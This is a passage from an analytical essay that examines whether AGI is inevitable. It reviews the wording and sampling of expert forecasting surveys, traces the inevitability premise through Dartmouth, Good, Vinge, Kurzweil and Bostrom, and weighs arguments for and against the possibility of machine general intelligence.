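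The missing assumption can't explain much of the gap. For it to turn 30% into 2%, respondents would have to believe that something was more than 90% likely to disrupt science within 20 years. A better guess is that thinking about particular jobs brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Neither wording is obviously the right one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models, attributes the later date to FAOL also requiring economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues had told both groups to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

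Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement. The spread of opinion is more relevant to inevitability than any of these dates. For 2103, the estimates for a quarter of respondents are below 25%, and those for another quarter are practically 100%. For FAOL alone, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. With the original averaging method, the FAOL curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

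Few readers hear about that curve. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Predicting what a panel will say

The simplest fix is to ask for a probability and a date separately, as the LEAP panel did in 2026, when its experts gave 80% and 2050. Some of LEAP's questions are complicated in a different way, because panellists have to predict what they themselves will later say.

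The dispute over this wording began with a question about three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. In fact it had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best match in 2030. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

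- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Even a perfect reasoner can give different probabilities for rapid progress and for the panel choosing "rapid". In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

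The best answer to the third question, which doesn't ask for a probability, depends on the scoring. If someone gave rapid progress a 23% chance and expected every panellist to recognise it if it happened, their best answer was 23%, because the institute penalised squared errors. Under a penalty for absolute errors, it would have been zero. Probably few respondents worked this out while reading a question three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

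The institute corrected its text, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panellists. But it defended the method, arguing that votes can be counted, whereas nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" if people still disagree in 2030 about what happened. Ezra Karger of the institute added that even an expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can give a useful forecast of what the others will say. titotal accepts the case for questions that can be scored, but wants the institute to ask for people's own beliefs as well, since the institute can't tell from one number both what someone expects of AI and what they expect of the panel.

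The question behind the 80% figure asks for the probability that the panel will agree that AGI exists, not the probability that AGI will exist, so titotal's arithmetic still applies. If a forecaster answers 80% and expects the panel to recognise real AGI with 90% probability and never to announce it wrongly, that answer implies an 89% probability of AGI. If the forecaster is sure the panel would recognise AGI, but sees a 30% chance of a false announcement if it never comes, the same answer implies only 71%. The answer can therefore differ from the forecaster's probability of AGI by roughly ten points in either direction, which is far less than the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

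### Who answers, who asks, and how well they forecast

People who find a question absurd may not answer it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was "biased" and "a waste of time". They tried to measure the problem by emailing 28 people who had not replied and pressing them to answer. Three did, and the dates they gave were not consistently later than the rest. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three answers are too few to settle the matter, and a critic like Dreyfus is among the least likely to respond to pressure. The sample also overrepresented people who take AGI seriously, since 42% of the answers came from people at AGI conferences that the two had hosted or organised.

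AI Impacts took more care to avoid a skewed sample. It offered participants $50, described the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, and got answers from 15% of the working addresses. Grace and colleagues then compared 369 people who had answered with 589 who had not. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who had answered as among those who had not, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a more representative sample might have produced an earlier date. But the comparison covers jobs, regions and citation counts, so it can't show whether people who think HLMI is impossible were less willing to answer.

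Katja Grace, who has led the surveys since 2016, replied to critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size, and notes that the UCL survey's rate was 4%. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Only about one in ten respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. Among respondents who had given those effects little thought, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad was still 5%.

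That is a good answer to the charge Grace mostly faces, that worried people inflated the risk figures, but it has less bearing on whether HLMI will arrive. After the 2024 survey, whose results she described as "coming soon", AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

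Some critics suspect that the survey serves its funders, who in 2023 were Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grace replies that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to respondents precisely to reduce bias. She says it would be odd to spend $100,000 on removing bias and then put it back. Her reply is persuasive about motive, but honest researchers can still reuse a question that has an assumption built in. In 2011 Bostrom and a colleague, Anders Sandberg, asked for the years by which human-level machines would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Müller and Bostrom asked for years at the same three probabilities a year later, and AI Impacts has also done so. Keeping the wording lets researchers compare surveys over time, but each new survey then repeats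 the assumption that such machines will arrive.

The remaining objection is that AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and Grace mostly concedes this. She calls their predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and says readers should treat them as rough estimates. The combined forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the following 14 months, which included the launch of ChatGPT.

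More recent forecasters have also struggled to predict much shorter periods. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for AI at the time. In May, the month the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours, so most of the rise the experts had expected by December had already happened.

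Grace argues that the surveys are still worth doing because governments have to bet on the future of AI whatever they do, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. She also values the surveys for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about it. Both are sound reasons to survey researchers, and they apply equally to asking how likely HLMI is ever to arrive, which AI Impacts did not ask in 2023.

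## Why the assumption took hold in the field

When AI researchers are surveyed about what year human-level AI will arrive, nearly all of them name one. They may have good reasons to expect it. They also work in a field whose goal since 1955 has been to build thinking machines, and people tend to believe that the goals they work towards are achievable. Both explanations can be true, because the cause of a belief can differ from the reasons for it. A child may believe that smoking causes cancer only because a teacher said so, but the belief is still well supported by evidence the child has never seen. So how researchers came to assume that AGI is inevitable can't show that the assumption is false, though it does affect how much weight their agreement deserves.

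### From conjecture to law

Researchers often have to start from an unproven assumption. A mathematician looking for a proof, for example, works as if one exists. The founders of AI did the same. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for ten researchers to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The study would "proceed on the basis of the conjecture" that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues did not argue for the conjecture, and their goals did not require them to. They hoped for "a significant advance" on a few problems, such as getting machines to use language, which was possible even if some other part of intelligence could not be described that precisely.

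The conjecture is the first step of the inevitability premise, that the machine is possible. McCarthy and colleagues did not claim that anyone would build it, and they gave no date. But their belief that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, rather than the limits of 1955 computers, made the goal sound closer than it was.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good added a motive for building AGI. He imagined a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

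Good also tried to estimate what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he admitted that the value might be negative. Yet he doubted that anyone would spend more than £100 million to build it, so he did not assume that its enormous value would guarantee funding. Still, in a passage that *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but largely right about the design, which he guessed would be a vast artificial neural network that learns from positive and negative reinforcement.

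Vernor Vinge wrote in Omni magazine in 1983 that "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own," though he was less sure how this would happen. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge was concerned partly as a novelist. He assumed that progress would continue unless a catastrophe interrupted it, and complained that anyone who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now "needs a nuclear war in between".

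In 1993 Vinge gave a fuller argument at a NASA symposium. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, and improvements to the human brain. Having several routes, he wrote, was another reason for confidence. If four routes were independent and each had a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 94%. But Vinge noted that the first three depended largely on better hardware, so they could fail together. Improved human brains would not be AGI, and closer links between people and machines need not be either, so someone could accept his argument for the singularity and still doubt that anyone will build AGI.

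Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He then wrote the sentence that best sums up the inevitability premise: "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought competition would defeat any law against it. His claim is conditional on that "if", though Fisher and Severini treat him as a strong transformationalist. Just before that sentence, he acknowledged that critics of machine intelligence might be right, or that the brain might have ten billion times the computing power of the machines of 1992. In either case, he wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". He was certain that people would bring about the singularity if it was possible. Later in the same essay, however, he called it "an inevitable consequence"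 of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. His own list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

Ray Kurzweil predicted AGI unconditionally. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage supplies the tools for the next, so progress speeds up, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more money, which speeds progress further. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, improves exponentially until it is exhausted, and then another takes over. His best evidence was the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, which doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Transistor chips were the fifth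 method in this series, so he expected growth in computing to continue after Moore's law ended, which he thought would happen by 2019.

Kurzweil then extended his argument from computing to technology in general. He argued that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure is correct if every decade counts in full at the rate reached by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The larger problem is that "years of progress" can't be measured the way calculations per dollar can. Kurzweil's law is also hard to test because it predicts that when one method stalls, another will take over. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks the overall curve will flatten, as the curves for individual methods do.

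### Surveys take the place of laws

Nick Bostrom also argued from hardware at first. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computing and made a case for superhuman AI in the first third of this century. By the time of his influential book *Superintelligence* (2014), he had rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts to conclude that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century.

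Fisher and Severini argue that this was circular. They think the experts had probably absorbed the ideas of Vinge and Kurzweil, so Bostrom was bringing back the arguments he had rejected, now with "an air of scientific credibility". "Double counting" would be a more exact name for the fault. Even if Kurzweil's argument is good, the answers of a hundred researchers who have accepted it are not a hundred further reasons to believe it.

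Correlated errors can greatly reduce the information in a survey. If every pair of respondents' errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of n opinions is only as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the 170 people whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed would be equivalent to about three independent respondents, and surveying thousands more would not raise that number to four.

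Fisher and Severini say the respondents had likely absorbed these ideas, but they have no data on what the respondents had read. The most direct test would be to ask researchers what convinced them that AGI will be built, when it did, and whether they already believed it when they entered the field. Without such a survey, there are three indirect tests.

If the charge is right, singularity thinking should have been common in the field before the survey of 2012 and 2013. Fisher and Severini say it was pervasive, but they also quote Ben Goertzel's 2007 remark that "the vast majority" of AI researchers were "deeply skeptical" of Kurzweil's outlook. The "never" votes at Dartmouth's anniversary conference in 2006 also suggest scepticism. The charge is more plausible for the people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, because about 68% of them came from conferences run by the survey's creators,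 as Fisher and Severini point out. But that share evidently includes the philosophy and theory conference, which had many sceptics, so the AGI conferences, where Kurzweil's outlook was probably most common, supplied less than 68% of the sample.

If the belief spread from singularity writers, people further from them should also give different answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compares machine learning researchers, whose median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2057, with two groups who had answered a nearly identical question for another researcher, Toby Walsh. Roboticists said 2065 and other AI experts said 2061. The paper cites this agreement as evidence that the result is robust. But the three groups would also agree closely if they had all absorbed the same idea, so the comparison cannot settle whether they did. AI Impacts' later survey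 may be more informative. Few of its respondents had taken a particular interest in the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so if the others picked up the belief from singularity writers, most of them probably did so second-hand.

Finally, a belief that people merely inherit should not change much with events. AI Impacts' combined date for HLMI jumped around the launch of ChatGPT, which suggests that researchers were responding to results. But the surveys assumed that HLMI would eventually arrive, so they could record changes of mind only about the date. The charge that researchers inherited their belief in eventual arrival therefore remains open. It is strong enough to rule out Müller and Bostrom's survey as independent support for the premise, but it does not show that researchers believe in AGI only because Kurzweil did.

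### Who joins the field, and who employs them

A belief can become common in a field without anyone being persuaded, because people who already hold it are more likely to join. Suppose that half of 1,000 equally well-informed students think AGI is achievable, and that 10% of the believers and 2% of the doubters go into AI research. The field gains 50 believers and 10 doubters, so 83% of its new members think AGI is achievable, although none of them has learned anything new about it.

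AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this happens in AI, and more strongly among those who work on AGI itself. It estimates that the effect biases forecasts by decades. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* gives other possible reasons why AGI researchers expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do. They may know more about the subject, or they may suffer from the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take. Others should give their forecasts the most weight if they know more, but discount them if the cause is selection or the planning fallacy.

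Answers to the UCL survey were divided, so many doubters evidently do join the field, which limits how strong selection can be overall. Someone who wants to improve weather forecasts or medical scans has good reason to study AI without having any opinion on AGI.

A bias of a few decades would ruin a forecast for 2040, but it matters little to the claim that AGI will come eventually. The more serious problem for the inevitability premise is that people who think AGI is impossible may never enter the field. They have no date to give, so comparing different groups' dates cannot show how many of them are missing. Even then, selection would not make the believers wrong. Nearly all oncologists believe that chemotherapy works and nearly all astrologers believe in astrology, and both groups chose their profession partly because of what they believed, but the oncologists can produce good evidence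 for their belief.

Employers reinforce the effect. OpenAI and its main competitors want to build AGI, and they have the money and hardware to pursue it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that even top universities have only a fraction of these companies' computing power, which gives industry an advantage in setting the field's goals. They describe a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt a goal with too little scientific or social merit. Their examples include the decades in which the field neglected neural networks while industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. That example shows how wrong a field's consensus can be, but it doesn't particularly support doubts about AGI, because the consensus then was against the method behind today's most capable systems.

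Blili-Hamelin and 15 colleagues, a group that includes two people at Google, argued at a leading machine learning conference in 2025 that the field should replace its single goal, AGI, with many specific ones. They also want the field to spread computing power more evenly among these goals and give other disciplines and affected communities a say in choosing them. They grant that some recent definitions of AGI avoid some of the problems, but they don't think a better definition would justify keeping it as the goal. They argue that the appeal of AGI lies in having one large goal, which conflicts with having many, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them.

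Their proposal makes sense only if the field can choose what it works on, so it is an argument against treating AGI as a fixed destination. It is a weaker argument that AGI will not be built, because academics could adopt every recommendation while the companies kept pursuing AGI, and a general system might emerge from work on many specific goals.

### Assuming arrival in order to plan

Some researchers write as if AGI will certainly arrive, even though they aren't certain of it. Work on keeping AGI under control is useful only if somebody builds it, so the people who do this work sensibly concentrate on the cases where somebody does. Fire brigades similarly start a drill by assuming that the building is on fire.

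Preparing for AGI can be worthwhile even if AGI is unlikely. If preparing costs C and would prevent harm worth H in the event of AGI, it is worth doing whenever the probability of AGI is greater than C/H. If the harm is 20 times the cost, any chance above 5% is enough. A safety researcher who thinks AGI has at most a 50% chance of being built can therefore spend a career preparing for it, and begin every paper with "when AGI arrives", without being inconsistent.

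Readers can easily mistake this working assumption for a finding. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many prominent researchers, about the risk of extinction from AI. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that "scientists and experts" had declared AI an existential threat and that the world must take them seriously. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the warning as the uniform view of experts, who disagree even about whether AI is on course to transform society. A person who thought AGI fairly unlikely could have signed the statement, because even a small chance of extinction is worth warning about.

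The assumption also leaves planners with no reason to study how governments might prevent AGI, or whether preventing it would be wise. To study those questions, they would need to estimate the probability that AGI will arrive instead of taking its arrival for granted.

### What company leaders write

Company leaders have a more obvious interest in the belief. Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, said that "AGI is coming very, very soon" at the White House in January 2025, when he helped announce Stargate, a vast programme of data centres. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote him as an example of executives and investors presenting AGI as inevitable. They argue that the term is too vague to describe any real technology and that it helps companies attract money and avoid accountability. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies,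 calls AGI central to their pitch to investors. It says that talk of AGI lends "a veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI, on the reasoning that if one company doesn't build it another will, and that this gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* extends its criticism of Altman's 2024 essay to a much longer one that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a few weeks later. It finds that both essays present AGI as the next stage of history. The best evidence is in Altman's essay, which puts an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and reduces decades of rival methods and enormous spending to three words, "deep learning worked".

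The case against Amodei is weaker. In the passage that the paper relies on most, he writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could help it get there sooner. This is a hedged claim about politics. Amodei also criticises AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation". The paper treats this disclaimer as a way to gain a prophet's authority while seeming to refuse it. That may be so, but if boasts and disclaimers both count as evidence for the same conclusion, it is hard to say what Amodei could have written that would count against it.

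The paper acknowledges that a close reading of two essays cannot show whether they persuaded anyone. The essays could not have produced the UCL result, since they appeared in September and October 2024 and the survey closed that July. Earlier, similar statements may have had some influence. The two men had worked among AI researchers for years, so they may also have been repeating what many of their colleagues already thought.

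### Interested people can be right

None of these causes makes the belief false. A drug company profits when people believe its drug works, and sometimes the drug does work. When a source benefits from being believed, it is sensible to look for evidence that does not depend on that source and to check how its earlier claims turned out.

The company leaders have a good record on recent progress. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers them biased and too optimistic, but also "among the most right about recent progress". They have seen the next generation of systems before anyone else. The review guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, perhaps by only a few years. Some of their critics have a worse record. The AI Now Institute wrote of "the shallowness of today's AI models" in 2025, about a year before METR measured a time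 horizon of three hours.

Results like these have changed the minds of people with less at stake. The best evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked the same experts twice and found that they expected AI to have a greater impact the second time. Some may have followed the mood of their colleagues, but a year of rapid progress is a good reason to expect more from AI, even if some people profit from that expectation.

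Company leaders have shown that they can judge roughly what their systems will do in a year or so. That record gives some support to a trend argument over a short period, but it does not test the claim that AGI must come eventually. Sarma and colleagues point out that no expert can have a track record of predicting AGI, however much they know about current systems.

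## Whether a general machine intelligence is possible

The first step of the inevitability premise is that a general machine intelligence is possible. People already have general intelligence, and the argument that a machine could have it too is based on what people are made of and how they came about. This argument does not depend on companies profiting from the belief in AGI or on researchers picking it up from one another, though both may be happening.

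### The argument from the brain

The argument has four steps.

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems.
3. A computer can calculate what a physical system will do, as closely as the purpose requires.
4. A computer with the right program could therefore do what a brain does.

The first step is true by definition, since people are the standard for AGI. The second fits what biologists know about the brain and every other organ. Most of the dispute is about the third. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a strong version of it, the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He meant a quantum computer, because an ordinary one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. The principle is an unproved conjecture, but the argument doesn't require a perfect simulation. A brain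 stays intelligent despite a cold, caffeine or the loss of some of its cells, so a copy could get many details wrong and still do the same work.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turns the argument into a forecast. He writes that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that follow laws, and that people will have the capacity to emulate it "before long", meaning within centuries. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. If people do this, he argues, there will be AI, which he defines as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters".

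A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention, so a nuclear war would count, and so would a decision that AGI is a bad idea. His claim is therefore weaker than Sam Harris's, which allowed for disasters but not for a change of mind. If researchers kept trying for centuries and never learned how to build AGI, Chalmers would be mistaken, because the capacity he predicted would not exist. Counting every possible failure as a defeater would make his argument trivial. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, which nobody in 2010 had come close to doing, and he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at only "somewhere over one-half".

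To support the forecast, Chalmers points to steady progress in understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. The main difficulty is probably finding out which details matter and measuring them in a real brain, rather than computing power. The argument shows that this knowledge would be enough, but it doesn't show that anyone will obtain it. On computing power, Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, cite estimates of about 1,000 calculations a second for a very crude simulation of one neuron and 1.2 million for a realistic simulation of its electrical behaviour. For a brain of 100 billion neurons, that is between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ calculations a second. The most powerful supercomputer when they wrote could do 10¹⁶, though more detailed models of each neuron would need thousands of times more computation.

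### A blind search that succeeded

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in the 1970s that if evolution, a blind, mechanical process, could produce human intelligence, human engineers can probably do it too. Chalmers has since made the same argument. Engineers also have some advantages over evolution. They can select for intelligence directly, whereas natural selection also shaped much else, such as immune systems and the parasites they fight. Engineers can also run their machines on electricity instead of reinventing the chemistry that powers a cell.

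Shulman and Bostrom find a gap in this reasoning. Even if intelligence were so hard to evolve that it appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Every evolved civilisation would observe the same thing, however rare such civilisations are, so this observation alone can't show that intelligence is easy to evolve.

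How far this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled dispute about what people can infer from their own existence. According to the "self-indication assumption", your existence favours hypotheses under which there are more observers. Intelligent life would be far more common if it evolved easily, so on this view your existence is strong evidence that it does. Some philosophers object to drawing such a conclusion from almost no empirical evidence. Rival views rely on the evolutionary record, such as the timing of the main steps and the cases in which similar abilities evolved separately. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but that it rules out many possible reasons for the difficulty. They think the evolutionary argument should still raise people's confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

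Shulman and Bostrom also estimate the computing power needed to repeat evolution's search by brute force. Simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second, though their inputs seem to put the low end nearer 10³⁴. Ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would raise the 10¹⁶ calculations a second possible in 2012 to about 10³¹, the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

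A single success, however lucky, proves that intelligence is possible. The selection effect and the amount of computation required therefore don't change P(possible), but they do affect how long a search might take, and so P(success) in the product from the first section.

### Possible, but perhaps not by these methods

Deutsch, whose principle gives the argument from the brain its strongest support, thinks that AGI should be achievable but does not expect current methods to achieve it. Trying to create AGI without understanding how it works, he wrote in 2012, is like "expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough". In *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy*, Velthoven and Marcus (2024) explain that Deutsch follows the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who held that people form theories by guessing, rather than by deriving them from observations, and then use tests and criticism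 to get rid of the bad guesses. Machine learning, as Velthoven and Marcus describe it, instead assigns more probability to whatever fits the data. Deutsch therefore thinks that AGI first needs a breakthrough in philosophy, an account of how people come up with explanations and criticise them.

The evolution argument challenges this view, because evolution produced creative animals without any theory of creativity. Deutsch could answer that evolution does work by guessing and eliminating, much as Popper described, and that it took a very long time. But then the lack of a philosophical theory would not be the obstacle. Present methods also fit the description less well than those of 2012 did. Reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever works, looks more like guessing and testing than like generalising from examples. Deutsch may still be right that something essential is missing. If so, a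 trend in current systems could level off well short of AGI, but that would not make AGI any less possible.

### A system that mathematics cannot model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can ever write the program for it. They accept that the brain is physical and call their position a strict materialism. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. But the brain is a complex system, by which they mean one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes.

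The formal part of their case uses ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a typical single player's wealth is multiplied by √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, so it shrinks by about 5% each time and drifts towards zero. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic in a much deeper way. In their view, a learning system's past results are a reliable guide only if its future data come from the same distribution as its training data, which never happens in an open world.

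This removes any guarantee of success, but it doesn't make failure certain. Even in the gamble, a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round will typically gain about 0.6% a round, because √(1.125 × 0.9) ≈ 1.006. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that the gamble is far simpler than real complex systems. Still, they need to show that no program could cope with a changing world, and the absence of a guarantee doesn't show that.

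Their account of the brain complicates this argument. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with an open world without a complete mathematical model of it. They would answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can do only what its model specifies. But the model that engineers specify may be far simpler than a brain interacting with its surroundings. When engineers train a neural network, they specify a learning procedure, and the network acquires skills that nobody programmed.

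AGI doesn't need a model of the brain unless the brain's way of producing intelligence is the only one. Landgrebe and Smith point out that drugs and psychiatric illness impair thinking by disturbing only part of the system, and infer that intelligent behaviour requires the whole. But this is evidence about brains, and other intelligent systems may not need the same parts, just as an electric car runs without the fuel pump that a petrol car needs.

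Their objection to the argument from the brain is better. Simulating a brain from basic physics would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. This is a serious obstacle to simulating a brain particle by particle, though simulating its neurons would require far less information. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. But a person also follows a single trajectory and can't predict the future either. A machine that handled new situations as well as one competent person would count as generally intelligent.

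Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their thesis is compatible with simulation being possible in principle, because they deny only that anyone can obtain the necessary models. They also dispute the evidence from benchmarks, but they grant that flawed tests cannot prove AGI impossible. Their argument gives a reason to doubt that researchers will succeed, which is a much weaker conclusion than that AGI is impossible.

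### Searle's room and Gödel's theorem

John Searle's 1980 objection concerns understanding rather than performance. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, yet he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so that even a perfect emulation of a brain might understand nothing.

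Some philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Chalmers argues that a system that duplicated the brain's internal computational structure would also duplicate the important aspects of its mental life. But the possibility of AGI does not depend on this dispute, because Searle assumes that the room gives good answers. Chalmers sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI does the same, so a system doesn't have to understand anything to meet it. Fisher and Severini attribute to Searle and another philosopher, Colin McGinn, the stronger view that intelligence can emerge only from biological evolution. That view would make "artificial intelligence" a misnomer, but it would not rule out a machine that could do everyone's job.

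The mathematician Roger Penrose, like the philosopher J. R. Lucas before him, argues from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. For any system of formal rules, F, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true. Penrose argues that a mathematician who follows this reasoning can see that G is true, and so must be doing something other than applying F. He applies the same argument to any other set of rules.

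But the mathematician has shown only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. If F were a complete description of the mathematician's own thinking, it would be far too complicated for anyone to check, and since mathematicians make mistakes, it might not be consistent. The essay *Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound calculation procedure". They could still be using an unsound procedure, or a sound one that nobody can prove to be sound, and a computer could do the same.

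The argument still has supporters, and *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) counts it among the serious challenges to the theory that the mind is a computer. But even if the argument succeeds, it does not rule out AGI. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that such processes would still be physical, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses them. That device would be a machine with general intelligence, although it would not be a computer in the usual sense, and the data centres now under construction would not help to create it. Rejecting this reply requires denying that the brain is a mechanical system at all, for example by holding that an immaterial mind intervenes in it.

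### A proof about learning

The companies that want to build AGI train models on data, much of it produced by people, rather than emulating brains. A proof that this method cannot work would therefore matter more to them than Penrose's arguments. Whether a neural network can achieve general intelligence depends on whether a suitable network exists and whether training will find it. The universal approximation theorems are encouraging on the first question. They show that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, but they do not provide a way to find the right settings.

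Finding the right settings can be very hard. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any settings fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, even for a tiny network with two hidden units and one output. No known method for solving NP-complete problems stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that this result concerns the worst case. Many practical cases may still be easy, and engineers routinely train networks with billions of settings.

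In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that the mind may be a form of computation, and that human-like AI is therefore possible in principle. But they claim that creating it by learning from data is intractable, so predictions of inevitable AGI in the foreseeable future are "false and misleading".

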